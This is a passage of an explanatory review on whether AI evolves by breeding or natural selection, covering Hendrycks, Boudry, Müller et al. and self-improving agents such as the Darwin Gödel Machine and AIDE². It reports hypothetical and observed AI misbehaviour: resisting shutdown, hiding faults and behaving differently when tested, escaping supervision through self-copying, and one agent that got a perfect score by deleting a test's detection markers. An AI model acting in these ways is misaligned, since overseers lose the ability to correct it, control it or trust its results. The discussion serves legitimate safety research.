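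The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputed the title's claim that evolution provides no evidence. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he argued that explaining one development in human history is no reason to stop using evolution as evidence altogether, since the same standard would rule out almost every argument from historical precedent. Pope replied that if culture made a human jump almost certain, whether or not intelligence generally tends to improve in jumps, then the jump can't be evidence of that tendency.

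Christiano's limit of 1 / P shows how much this disagreement matters. Pope in effect sets P close to 1, so the human jump leaves the odds that intelligence naturally improves in jumps almost unchanged. Someone who shares Kulveit's doubts might set P at 0.5, and the jump could then at most double those odds. Calling the jump "no evidence" is therefore too strong, but it is weak evidence even for a reader who gives Pope's explanation only an even chance of being right.

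Pope names two feedback loops that could cause a fast takeoff: AI systems that do AI research, and AI systems that seek out their own training data. He expects either to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, because neither would suddenly make learning many thousands of times faster. Mowshowitz thinks both loops resemble culture more than Pope allows, since people who work out how to educate their successors also improve the next generation of learners. Pope finds the comparison reasonable for AI that gathers its own training data but poor for AI that does AI research, because people have never been able to redesign their own brains.

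## Whether AI systems are naturally selected or bred

Christiano and Shah assumed that developers keep the AI systems they find useful and discard the rest. If so, AI development resembles animal breeding. Since 2023, other researchers have debated how long developers will stay in control. If they lose control, AI systems might evolve more like wild species, and the systems best at spreading would become common whether or not anyone found them useful.

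### Hendrycks's case for natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, expects developers to lose control. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin had formulated, and expects AI to meet all of them:

- Variation: companies, armies and individuals want AI for different purposes and will adapt it accordingly, so many different systems will exist at once.
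- Retention: each version resembles earlier ones. This is true even of a model that developers train from scratch, because they reuse designs, data and training methods that worked before.
- Differences in fitness: people use, copy and imitate some systems more than others.

Many ordinary products meet these conditions. Hendrycks's own example is the web browser. Internet Explorer became slow and displayed many sites badly, so people stopped using it, and Google's Chrome spread.

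He expects competition to make the selection strong. A company whose AI has produced good advertisements for a year can save money by no longer checking them, and rivals that keep checking fall behind. AI generations can also be very short. A mutation that gives a one per cent advantage needs 1,840 generations to spread through 10,000 people, which takes about 46,000 years. At one generation an hour, the same number of AI generations would take 77 days. Large models take weeks or months to train, so for now only parts of an AI system that are quicker to change, such as the written instructions for a model's behaviour, could have generations that short.

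By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that increases a system's own spread at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. He thinks such behaviour would often give a system an advantage. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. An AI will tend to last longer if its owner can't easily switch it off. An AI that only appears useful can sell as well as a useful one, as long as customers can't tell the difference.

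People would then gradually lose control as they handed more decisions to AI because it was cheaper and more reliable. Even selfish people depend on other people, but Hendrycks thinks AIs would eventually not depend on anyone. Human survival could then depend on AIs, as the survival of gorillas and tigers now depends on humans.

His evidence that competition already erodes safety comes from the history of the field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The neural networks that later became dominant are much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up a valuable safety property for better performance, but it doesn't show that AI systems have become more selfish.

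The economist Tyler Cowen objected, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that such an extreme conclusion needs a formal model. He wanted the model to assume that, at least in the early days, people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and that few people want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to assume that people can reward AIs according to results, as they do with employees, and stop investing in any that shirk.

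Even a tiny model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a selfish variant performs slightly better, so that people copy it 1 + a times as often as other variants, but developers catch and discard a fraction d of the selfish systems in each generation. Selfish variants then become more common only if

(1 + a) × (1 − d) > 1

If the advantage a is 0.1, catching one selfish system in eleven is enough to stop the spread. If developers catch only 5 per cent, the ratio of selfish systems to others grows by 4.5 per cent a generation, and the selfish share rises from 1 per cent to half in about 104 generations. Neither Hendrycks nor Cowen estimates a or d. Most of the later debate is in effect about whether people will be able and willing to recognise bad systems and stop copying them, which determines d.

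### Dogs, airlines and degrees of Darwinism

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Many breeds are still meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich say Hendrycks starts with a definition broad enough to cover breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for selection without a breeder.

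They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. AI development differs from the standard biological case in at least four:

- New variants come mainly from designers, since computers copy files almost perfectly.
- Designers can make large leaps or start again from scratch, whereas most genetic changes are small.
- Companies borrow each other's ideas, so lines of descent become tangled.
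- People who can foresee some of the consequences choose which systems to keep.

Boudry and Friederich regard the last difference as the most important. Even if variants arose at random, the selectors' aims would decide which traits spread. They therefore call AI "domesticated", but add that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal AI.

They also doubt that market competition must make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines with bad safety records. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. However, plane crashes are conspicuous and kill the airline's own customers. An AI might do harm that its buyers don't notice, or that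 falls on other people, and customer choice would then do little to discourage it.

Boudry and Friederich extend their argument to AI that improves itself. They reason that a highly intelligent system would plan its own development, so its evolution would not be blind even if humans had lost control of it. This is convincing for a single AI or a group that acts together. But if many AIs designed their own successors and competed for the same computers, the designs that spread most would become common, whatever each designer had planned. Similarly, companies plan ahead, but some still go bankrupt. Foresight changes which variants appear, a case that Harris's theorems address, but it doesn't end selection among them.

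### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Szathmáry also described the survival of the common, the fittest and everybody. They define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, according to the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*.

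The paper distinguishes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, humans set the criteria and control which systems reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves and the environment determines which persist. Tierra, a program in which pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an example of the ecosystem scenario. It has produced parasites, and parasites of those parasites, but only inside a sealed environment.

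Müller and his co-authors expect AI to evolve faster than animals do. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, lists Lamarckian inheritance and deliberate design among the reasons, as Farmer and Belin do. An AI might also work out what ability it lacked, find existing code that provides it, and add that code to itself. The biologist Rob Brooks, writing in Stuff, compares this to horizontal gene transfer, in which organisms acquire genes from organisms other than their parents.

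Their main objection to comparing AI development with domestication is that farmers bred animals for traits that had no bearing on control. A cow that gives more milk is no harder to fence in, and changing an animal's fur doesn't help it escape. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, the main advantage humans have over the animals they control. As AI gets better at understanding people and computers, it may also get better at evading supervision.

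Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and the programs now far surpass every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He is right that ability doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape. But a chess program is skilled only at chess, while developers want general systems that can write software, persuade people and carry out long tasks unsupervised. These abilities would make escape easier for any system that tended towards it. Breeding experiments also give some reason to expect unplanned changes, since guppies bred for larger brains explored more.

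### Who counts as a breeder?

Müller and his co-authors objected that Boudry and Friederich assume that copying is centrally controlled. In practice, many developers publish their models' parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Users, hobbyists and competitors can then copy and alter the models cheaply for different purposes. A company may select for docility, while a social media platform that adopts its model selects for whatever keeps people scrolling, and criminals select for skill at attacks.

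Boudry answers that selection by many people without a central plan is still breeding, as it was when thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops. He adds that differing tastes among the people selecting AIs should make it less likely that all AIs end up with the same dangerous traits, just as different breeders produced very different dogs. When people select AIs for harmful purposes, he blames those people and not blind evolution.

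That reply works when the selectors want different things. But most customers want AI to be cheap, and a shared preference like this can have results none of them intended.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 20 copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The copies, or agents, differed only in their prompts, which are their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers' program replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents did not know the payment rule and got no feedback.

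In one market, each wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to get 80 per cent right to break even. Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Their average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, but charging for tokens favoured prompts with instructions such as "Do not write a single word".

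In the market that charged for words, one lineage usually took over while becoming much worse at the task. By the last round, the descendants of a single founder made up 93 per cent of the agents on average. For comparison, the researchers ran a version that replaced two random agents each round with reworded copies of random others. The largest lineage in that version reached only 32 per cent, although agents were replaced at nearly the same rate.

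Because people wrote the payment rules, Boudry could classify both markets as breeding. But nobody in the experiment wanted wrong answers, so human selection doesn't guarantee the traits that humans want. The effect depends on nobody penalising mistakes, and a customer who checked the sums would soon have gone elsewhere. It is most likely in work that customers can't or don't check.

### Deception and the limits of testing

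The April paper also argued that AI models already show some skill at deception, and that unwanted behaviour can survive safety training until a hidden trigger sets it off. A breeder who can't tell which systems are unsafe can't select against them. Boudry considers it premature to call this deception. He argues that language models continue text in plausible ways, so a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI might say. When such behaviour appears, companies retrain the model, so deceptiveness currently reduces fitness.

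In July 2026, PNAS published a short comment by Boudry together with a response. In the response, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say it doesn't matter whether an AI's deception evolved or came from training. Either way, deception gives the AI influence over people, which could help it gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with variation.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that deception requires something to gain. A moth whose wings mimic another animal leaves more offspring if it fools predators, but a language model in use doesn't spread any further by fooling its users. This is too strong, because a version that conceals a fault during testing is more likely to reach the public, and developers are then more likely to build on it. Boudry and Friederich's earlier argument is better. They accept that a scheming AI might subvert its own selection,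 but argue that natural selection would explain its deceptiveness only if the trait built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Nobody has shown that this has happened. An AI that acquired deceptive habits in a single training run could still be dangerous, but evolution would not explain those habits.

The July reply makes a related point about testing. As AI systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses. The chance that n independent tests reveal the fault at least once is

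1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

A fault that occurs on average once in 10,000 uses has about a 9.5 per cent chance of appearing in 1,000 tests, and raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 30,000 tests. If people use the model a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Boudry points out that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genes, although he and Friederich also mention that potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties by accident. An AI, unlike a dog or a potato, might also recognise that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the fault.

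### Computer viruses as a precedent

Boudry agrees that AIs reproducing without supervision would be dangerous and very hard to eradicate. He acknowledges in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that centuries of effort have eliminated only one infectious disease, smallpox. Müller and his co-authors warn that imperfect control could make matters worse, because attempts to delete self-copying AIs would favour those best at avoiding deletion, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

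But Boudry doubts that this would be the end of the world. Hackers have written new computer viruses for decades, some of which alter their own code, yet defenders have always caught up before every computer was infected. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely wipe out their prey. He expects a similar arms race, in which obedient AIs hunt down the escaped ones.

The record of defending against computer viruses is encouraging but limited. Boudry and Friederich describe most computer viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, because the viruses reproduce without mutating. Defenders have therefore mostly faced human programmers and have little experience with programs that improve on their own.

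The comparison with parasites and predators holds only for attackers that depend on their victims. The hunters who killed the last mammoths and moa did not depend on those animals. Boudry mentions these extinctions as an exception and says that escaped AIs, unlike those hunters, would face opponents as capable as themselves. Defending AIs could prevent a disaster if they stayed loyal and competitive, but they would not help much if the escaped AIs no longer needed people and had already pulled far ahead of them.

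### How close the ecosystem scenario is

Müller and his colleagues think that some current techniques are moving closer to the ecosystem scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code. Boudry points out that people chose the tests used to determine which versions it keeps. He also objects to their suggestion that AI may be approaching a "Wuhan moment", arguing that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and his colleagues reply that they meant that people knew before the pandemic how new diseases reach humans and could have regulated the risks better.

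They also cite findings that existing AI systems can copy themselves without explicit instructions. They acknowledge that this is not yet evolution. A self-copying lineage lasts only if each copy sets up at least one more, on average, before someone removes it or it loses access to computing power. Even a growing lineage would not evolve unless its copies had heritable differences that affected their spread.

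Domesticated species give mixed evidence on whether escaped AI could support itself. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can make organisms less able to live in the wild, but that many have returned to it anyway. AI models rely on expensive chips and a steady supply of electricity, which would make independent survival harder. But unlike feral animals, they could earn or steal money to buy what they need.

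*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking each AI system for five features: the ability to create new copies or instances by itself, heritable parts, a source of variation, pressures that select among variants, and access to outside resources such as cloud computing. This is more useful than asking how intelligent the system is, because evolvable AI could become dangerous well before it matched human abilities, just as a rabies virus manipulates its host without any intelligence.

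The two sides disagree more about timing than about policy. Müller and his co-authors invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm. Boudry distrusts the principle because rejecting a technology can also cost lives. But he supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents, and thinks it plausible that some will eventually get loose, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose.

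### From training to the next model

The answer can differ between the stages of an AI system's development. The table follows an ordinary language model.

| Stage | Who selects | For what | What passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | An automatic procedure set up by the developer | Low error and high scores | The adjusted parameters |
| Internal testing | The developer's staff | Ability, safety and low running costs | The parameters of the version they keep |
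| Release | Managers, within the limits set by regulators | Profit, reputation and speed to market | The whole model, if others can download it |
| User choice | Customers, other companies and hobbyists | Usefulness, price and agreeable answers | Prompts, memories, added tools and altered copies |
| Successor model | The developer's researchers, with help from AI | Whatever seems to have worked | Code, data, designs and training methods |

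Training usually adjusts one set of parameters repeatedly, so it is closer to learning than to selection among competing variants. What it rewards still matters, because a procedure that rewards answers people believe to be true also rewards convincing falsehoods. Internal testing is artificial selection in the ordinary sense, because staff compare several versions and keep the best.

Publishing a model's parameters can change who controls the copying. If a company runs the model only on its own computers, customers can stop using it but can't copy it. Once the company publishes the parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and modify them, and the company can't recall the copies. This creates many breeders and makes the ecosystem scenario easier to reach, because any one of them could set up a system that copies itself.

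User choice can act much faster than the other stages because changing a prompt takes seconds and needs no training. Rana and Singh mention a 2026 system that revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs. If such a system could also start new instances of itself and pay for them, it would have most of the five features on their list.

Whether a trait spreads depends on every stage of selection. Suppose flattering versions of a model pass internal tests half as often as candid ones, but attract three times as much use when they do. If developers base successors on the most popular versions, flattery has a relative fitness of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and spreads despite the tests. If they ignore popularity, its relative fitness is 0.5 and it declines. Cowen is therefore right that AI will evolve to please people, but Hendrycks is also right that what pleases people doesn't always serve them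 well.

At present, people or companies make the main choices at every stage, so the breeder scenario describes AI development better than the ecosystem scenario does. But the breeders have different aims, see only part of what they select, and increasingly rely on AI for help.

### Acceleration and displacement under each scenario

Breeding does not by itself create self-reinforcing selection, as the guppy experiments illustrate. But AI breeders have reasons to strengthen selection as AI improves, because better systems bring in money for further research and can help design their successors. Both feedback loops depend on business and engineering. They can also weaken, because once a model is good enough for a task, customers may start choosing by price.

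In the ecosystem scenario, selection could reinforce itself much as it does in theories of Machiavellian intelligence. Each AI's environment would include other AIs competing for the same computers and people trying to delete it, so improvements on one side would create pressure for improvements on the other. However, because the AIs would be competing to persist and copy themselves, selection would favour greater intelligence only when it helped a system spread more than the need for extra computing power hindered it. Small, simple programs might often do better.

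Displacement also works differently when AI systems are bred. Customers can replace one model with another in weeks, but, as Hanson stressed, the losing developer can copy the winner. Internet Explorer disappeared, for example, but Microsoft now offers Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Humans could still lose influence without any AI escaping if they keep handing over decisions because each handover saves money. *Instrumental succession*, a paper on this gradual transfer of agency, emphasises that AIs are engineered, whereas evolution shaped people to reproduce.

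Self-copying AIs could displace humans more directly, by competitive exclusion, if they used enough of something people need. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that such AIs would eventually divert resources vital to human survival. At first, they might compete with humans for little besides computing power and electricity, much as early humans and chimpanzees ate largely different foods. Competition would grow if AIs multiplied and began to take over farmland or fuel.

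## Evolution when the variants are designed

A dog breeder can choose only among the puppies that happen to be born, but an AI system that designs its successors determines which variants exist, even if people still decide which ones to keep.

Designing the variants makes variation directed instead of random. Harris points out that nearly all possible programs crash or get stuck in an endless loop, so random changes would rarely improve an AI. A language model that reads an error log and rewrites the faulty part is much more likely to make an improvement. The successor also receives the improvement directly, which is the Lamarckian inheritance that Farmer and Belin expected in 1990, and it can differ greatly from its parent after a single step.

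These differences should make adaptation faster, but they don't guarantee that it keeps accelerating.

### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs that people give it. The user supplies a starting program and an automatic way of scoring it. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some earlier programs from a database.
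2. It shows them and their scores to Google's Gemini language models, which propose changes.
3. It runs the changed programs and scores them.
4. It adds the promising ones to the database.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dated from 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity, and it made one operation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent.

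AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so faster Gemini training creates a feedback loop, though a weak one. If every round cut training time by another 1 per cent, halving it would take 69 rounds, and DeepMind expected each round to take months. People also chose the problems and wrote the scoring procedures.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that changes its own code. The name refers to computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

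It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. Engineers call this surrounding program the harness. In each of 80 rounds:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
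3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it shows that it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to another 140.
4. Any agent that still works and can edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

On SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same, so all the improvement came from the harness. The evolved harness also worked with other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 per cent of the tasks with the original harness and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

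Zhang and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the agent writing the changes gets better too. When the original agent wrote all the changes, scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is decent evidence that agents that were better at their tasks were also better at improving agents, at least when both jobs consist of writing code.

In another comparison, the system made very little progress when it kept no archive and always modified its latest working version. Two of the ancestors of the full system's best agent had scored worse than their parents, so keeping only the top scorer would have discarded both.

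People still chose the language model, the tests, the rule for picking parents and the rule for joining the archive, and the system could not change any of these. It therefore fits the breeder scenario, although it generates its own variants.

Later systems loosen some of these restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates a potential parent by how well its descendants perform. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves.

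### AIDE² and the ignition test

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, is the most informative of the 2026 systems about acceleration. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two loops, one inside the other.

In the inner loop, an agent receives a research task, such as training a model to make accurate predictions, and revises its solution until it has spent a fixed budget. It can see a public score while it works, but the system grades its final solution on hidden data. In the outer loop, another agent reads earlier inner agents' code and their grades, then proposes a rewrite of the inner agent's code. The rewrite becomes the new standard only if its average hidden grade is higher than the current version's. Because the budget is fixed, an agent can't earn a better grade by spending more.

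In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, of which the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. For comparison, an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. Srikanth and colleagues then tried the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-built agent |
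|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains are real, since they carried over to new tasks, but they flattened. After step 47, only the score on ALE-Bench clearly rose. Accepted rewrites also became rarer, with two in the first six attempts and five in the next 93. Two further runs produced only two and four accepted rewrites.

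Some of the early gains were probably easy, because the starting agent was a deliberately simplified version of an older one. It put the full history of its work into most of its prompts. The final agent used a short summary, which made prompts up to about 50 times smaller and left more of the budget for trying solutions. It also divided its attempts among five strategies, whereas the starting agent only kept refining its best solution so far.

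Such improvements can help as much as a better language model. With a budget of $20 per attempt, the small model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench with the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the starting harness. On MLE-Bench, however, the final harness gave Fable 5 no clear benefit.

Selection on a noisy grade can also preserve changes that do nothing. The seven accepted rewrites each raised the grade by about 0.011 on average, and Srikanth and colleagues regard differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs. One rule in the final agent was meant to stop it from choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the tests, they found that the rule had never changed a choice. A neutral mutation can spread in a similar way in biology when it sits next to a helpful one.

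In the main run, the same human-built agent proposed all the rewrites, using a stronger language model than the agents it was improving. The paper calls the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite is the starting point for the next, but the run shows how much an unchanging agent can improve others.

The researchers ran what they call an ignition test to find out whether the evolved agent had become better at improving other agents. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent, giving each three runs of 50 steps that started with the same inner agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The evolved agent got close to its final grade after roughly 20 steps and the human-built one after roughly 40. This could mean that the evolved agent makes improvements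 faster, but with only three runs each, it could also be chance, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

AI can also speed up research without modifying itself. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had nine AI agents work on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days by tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The work went much faster, but the agents were no better at research at the end than at the beginning. The problem also suited them because a computer could grade every attempt.

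### How much faster inherited learning is

Lo and Zhao compare three kinds of evolution mathematically. In their model, each generation lives in one of two environments, and each individual chooses between two actions, A and B. In the first environment, which occurs with probability p, everyone who chose A leaves the same number of offspring and everyone who chose B leaves none. In the other, the reverse happens. A lineage's inherited behaviour f is the share of its members that choose A.

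If p is 0.9, always choosing A looks best, but a lineage that did so would die out the first time the environment favoured B. Over many generations, a lineage grows fastest when f equals p. Lo and Zhao call the growth it loses by behaving differently its growth regret:

regret = p × ln(p / f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

This is the average shortfall in log growth per generation, and it measures how badly adapted a lineage is. It is zero only when f equals p.

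Suppose that p is 0.9 and almost the whole population has f = 0.5. The regret is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. To see what this means, consider a rare lineage with the optimal behaviour, f = 0.9. When the environment favours A, 90 per cent of the lineage reproduces, compared with 50 per cent of the rest, so its size relative to the rest is multiplied by 1.8. When the environment favours B, its relative size is multiplied by 0.2. Over ten generations, nine of which favour A, its relative size grows by a factor of 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40.

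If the optimal lineage starts as one individual in a million, selection alone needs about

ln(1,000,000) / 0.368 ≈ 38 generations

to bring it to half the population. The average behaviour is then 0.7, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9. If nobody had the optimal behaviour at the start, selection would achieve nothing, because the model has no mutation.

With Lamarckian inheritance added, the badly adapted lineage closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the optimum in each generation by learning, and passes on the improvement. After t generations, the gap is 0.4 × 0.9ᵗ. The average behaviour reaches 0.7 after 7 generations instead of 38. If the optimal lineage had started at one in a billion, selection would have needed about 56 generations, but learning would still have needed 7.

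Learning isn't always faster in the long run, though. Once the optimal lineage makes up most of the population, selection alone closes about 31 per cent of the remaining gap per generation (1 − e^(−0.368)), compared with 10 per cent for learning. On a typical path, selection alone would overtake learning after about 53 generations, but by then learning has closed all but 0.4 per cent of the gap, so the difference would hardly matter. Still, Lo and Zhao's result that inherited learning has the higher long-run rate holds only if learning closes more than about 31 per cent of the remaining gap each generation.

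In the third kind, agent-directed evolution, the badly adapted lineage also searches by creating several variants of its behaviour each generation. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to some maximum. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before. With a single variant that can close up to half the gap, the average behaviour in the example would typically reach 0.7 in two generations.

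Lo and Zhao's own example uses a milder change, in which p shifts from 0.4 to 0.6 and one individual in 10,000 already has the new optimal behaviour. Learning again closes 10 per cent of the gap per generation, and a variant can close up to half. The table gives the average number of generations needed to reduce regret to a given share of its starting value.

| Regret remaining | Selection alone | Inherited learning | Search with 1 variant | Search with 10 variants |
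|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Under selection alone, most of the time passes while the rare lineage becomes common. With inherited learning, each tenfold reduction in regret takes another 11 generations. This is much faster than selection alone, but regret falls by the same percentage each generation, so the absolute gains shrink.

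### Limits to search, and the wrong target

More variants always speed up adaptation in this model, with diminishing returns. If a variant can close at most half the gap, even an unlimited number of variants can't close more than half of it per generation before learning begins. In Lo and Zhao's example, reaching 1 per cent of the original regret takes 6.2 generations with one variant, 4.1 with five and about 3.7 with twenty.

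If a variant can close up to the whole gap, there is no such ceiling, but the returns still diminish. The contribution of n variants to the speed of adaptation is then proportional to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which is 1 for one variant and about 9.8 for 10,000. Ten thousand times as much search is therefore less than ten times as effective per generation.

This can still be worthwhile when speed matters more than money. Lo and Zhao mention OpenAI's work, announced in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Roughly 10,000 agents running in parallel took about 88 hours to reach a proposed solution to a famous problem about whether these equations can break down, and another 17 hours to write it out formally and verify it by computer. A developer who wants to save money would search less. If each variant adds 5 per cent to the basic cost of a generation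 and learning closes 10 per cent of the gap, the cheapest choice is nine variants when a variant can close the whole gap, five when it can close at most half and three when it can close at most a fifth. Searching less per generation therefore saves money on hard problems, where no attempt gets far.

All of this assumes that the evaluator rewards the best behaviour. Suppose the best behaviour is 0.9 but the evaluator rewards behaviour close to 0.8. The population's badly adapted lineage then approaches 0.8 as quickly as it would have approached 0.9, and its regret never falls below about 0.037. Adding variants only gets it to 0.8 sooner, which counts as an improvement by the evaluator's measure.

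In the model, selection eventually corrects the mistake because the real environment still determines how many offspring each lineage leaves, but the correction is slow. Once the learning lineage has settled at 0.8, a lineage with the right behaviour that starts as one millionth of the population needs about 377 generations to reach half of it, ten times as long as in the original example. The correction also works only if the evaluator doesn't affect reproduction. An AI developer who uses the same flawed test both to guide improvements and to decide which systems to keep would lose this correction.

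In one real example, researchers had the Darwin Gödel Machine try to reduce how often coding agents claim to have used a tool that they never ran. Lo and Zhao recount that one agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect these false claims.

AIDE² shows that this outcome isn't inevitable. Srikanth and colleagues tested how often its agents wrote code that looked fast in an isolated test but lost most of that speed, or crashed, in real use. The rate fell from 55 per cent for the starting agent to 32 per cent for the final one, although nobody had selected for this. The hidden grades may have helped. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the existing version on the public score, so a system that relied on that score might have accepted them. One rewrite also repaired a faulty scoring script instead of exploiting it.

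### Harris's tree of designs

Lo and Zhao assume that there is a best behaviour and that every variant moves towards whatever the evaluator rewards. Harris drops both assumptions. He represents evolution as a tree with infinitely many branches, in which each point is a program and its branches lead to the successors it might design. Each program determines the probability of each of its successors, while people determine a program's fitness, which here means how much computing power they give its descendants. Evolution on the tree only moves outwards, because no lineage returns to an earlier design.

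Fitness need not rise on such a tree. The simplest counterexample is a single chain in which each program designs one successor, slightly worse than itself. Selection can't prevent the decline because each program has only one successor. Fisher's theorem that selection raises mean fitness doesn't apply because it leaves out changes between parent and offspring, which may be enormous in self-design.

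A program's own fitness can also poorly predict how large its lineage will become. Suppose program A has a fitness of 4 but designs successors that all have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is twice as large as B's. After two generations they are equal, and after ten B's lineage is 256 times as large as A's.

Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent. It is the average factor by which a program's lineage multiplies per generation, taken over an indefinitely long time:

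lineage exponent = limit of (size of the lineage after t generations)^(1/t)

In the example, it is 1 for A and 2 for B. If one group of programs has a long-run growth factor reliably above that of all the others, that group takes over the population, however small it is at first. The exponent can stay the same or fall from parent to offspring, but it can't increase, because the parent's value already reflects its most successful line of descendants.

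This explains why it made sense for the Darwin Gödel Machine to keep agents that had scored worse than their parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine goes further by judging parents by their descendants, which gives a rough estimate of something like the lineage exponent. Nobody can measure the exponent itself, because it depends on descendants that do not exist yet.

Harris needs an additional condition, which he calls η-locking, to show that fitness reaches its maximum. At least a fixed share η of every program's successors must be locked copies, which have the same fitness as the original and produce only further copies of themselves. If the fitness that the tree can reach also has a ceiling, mean fitness converges to that ceiling, and almost all programs end up with fitness close to it.

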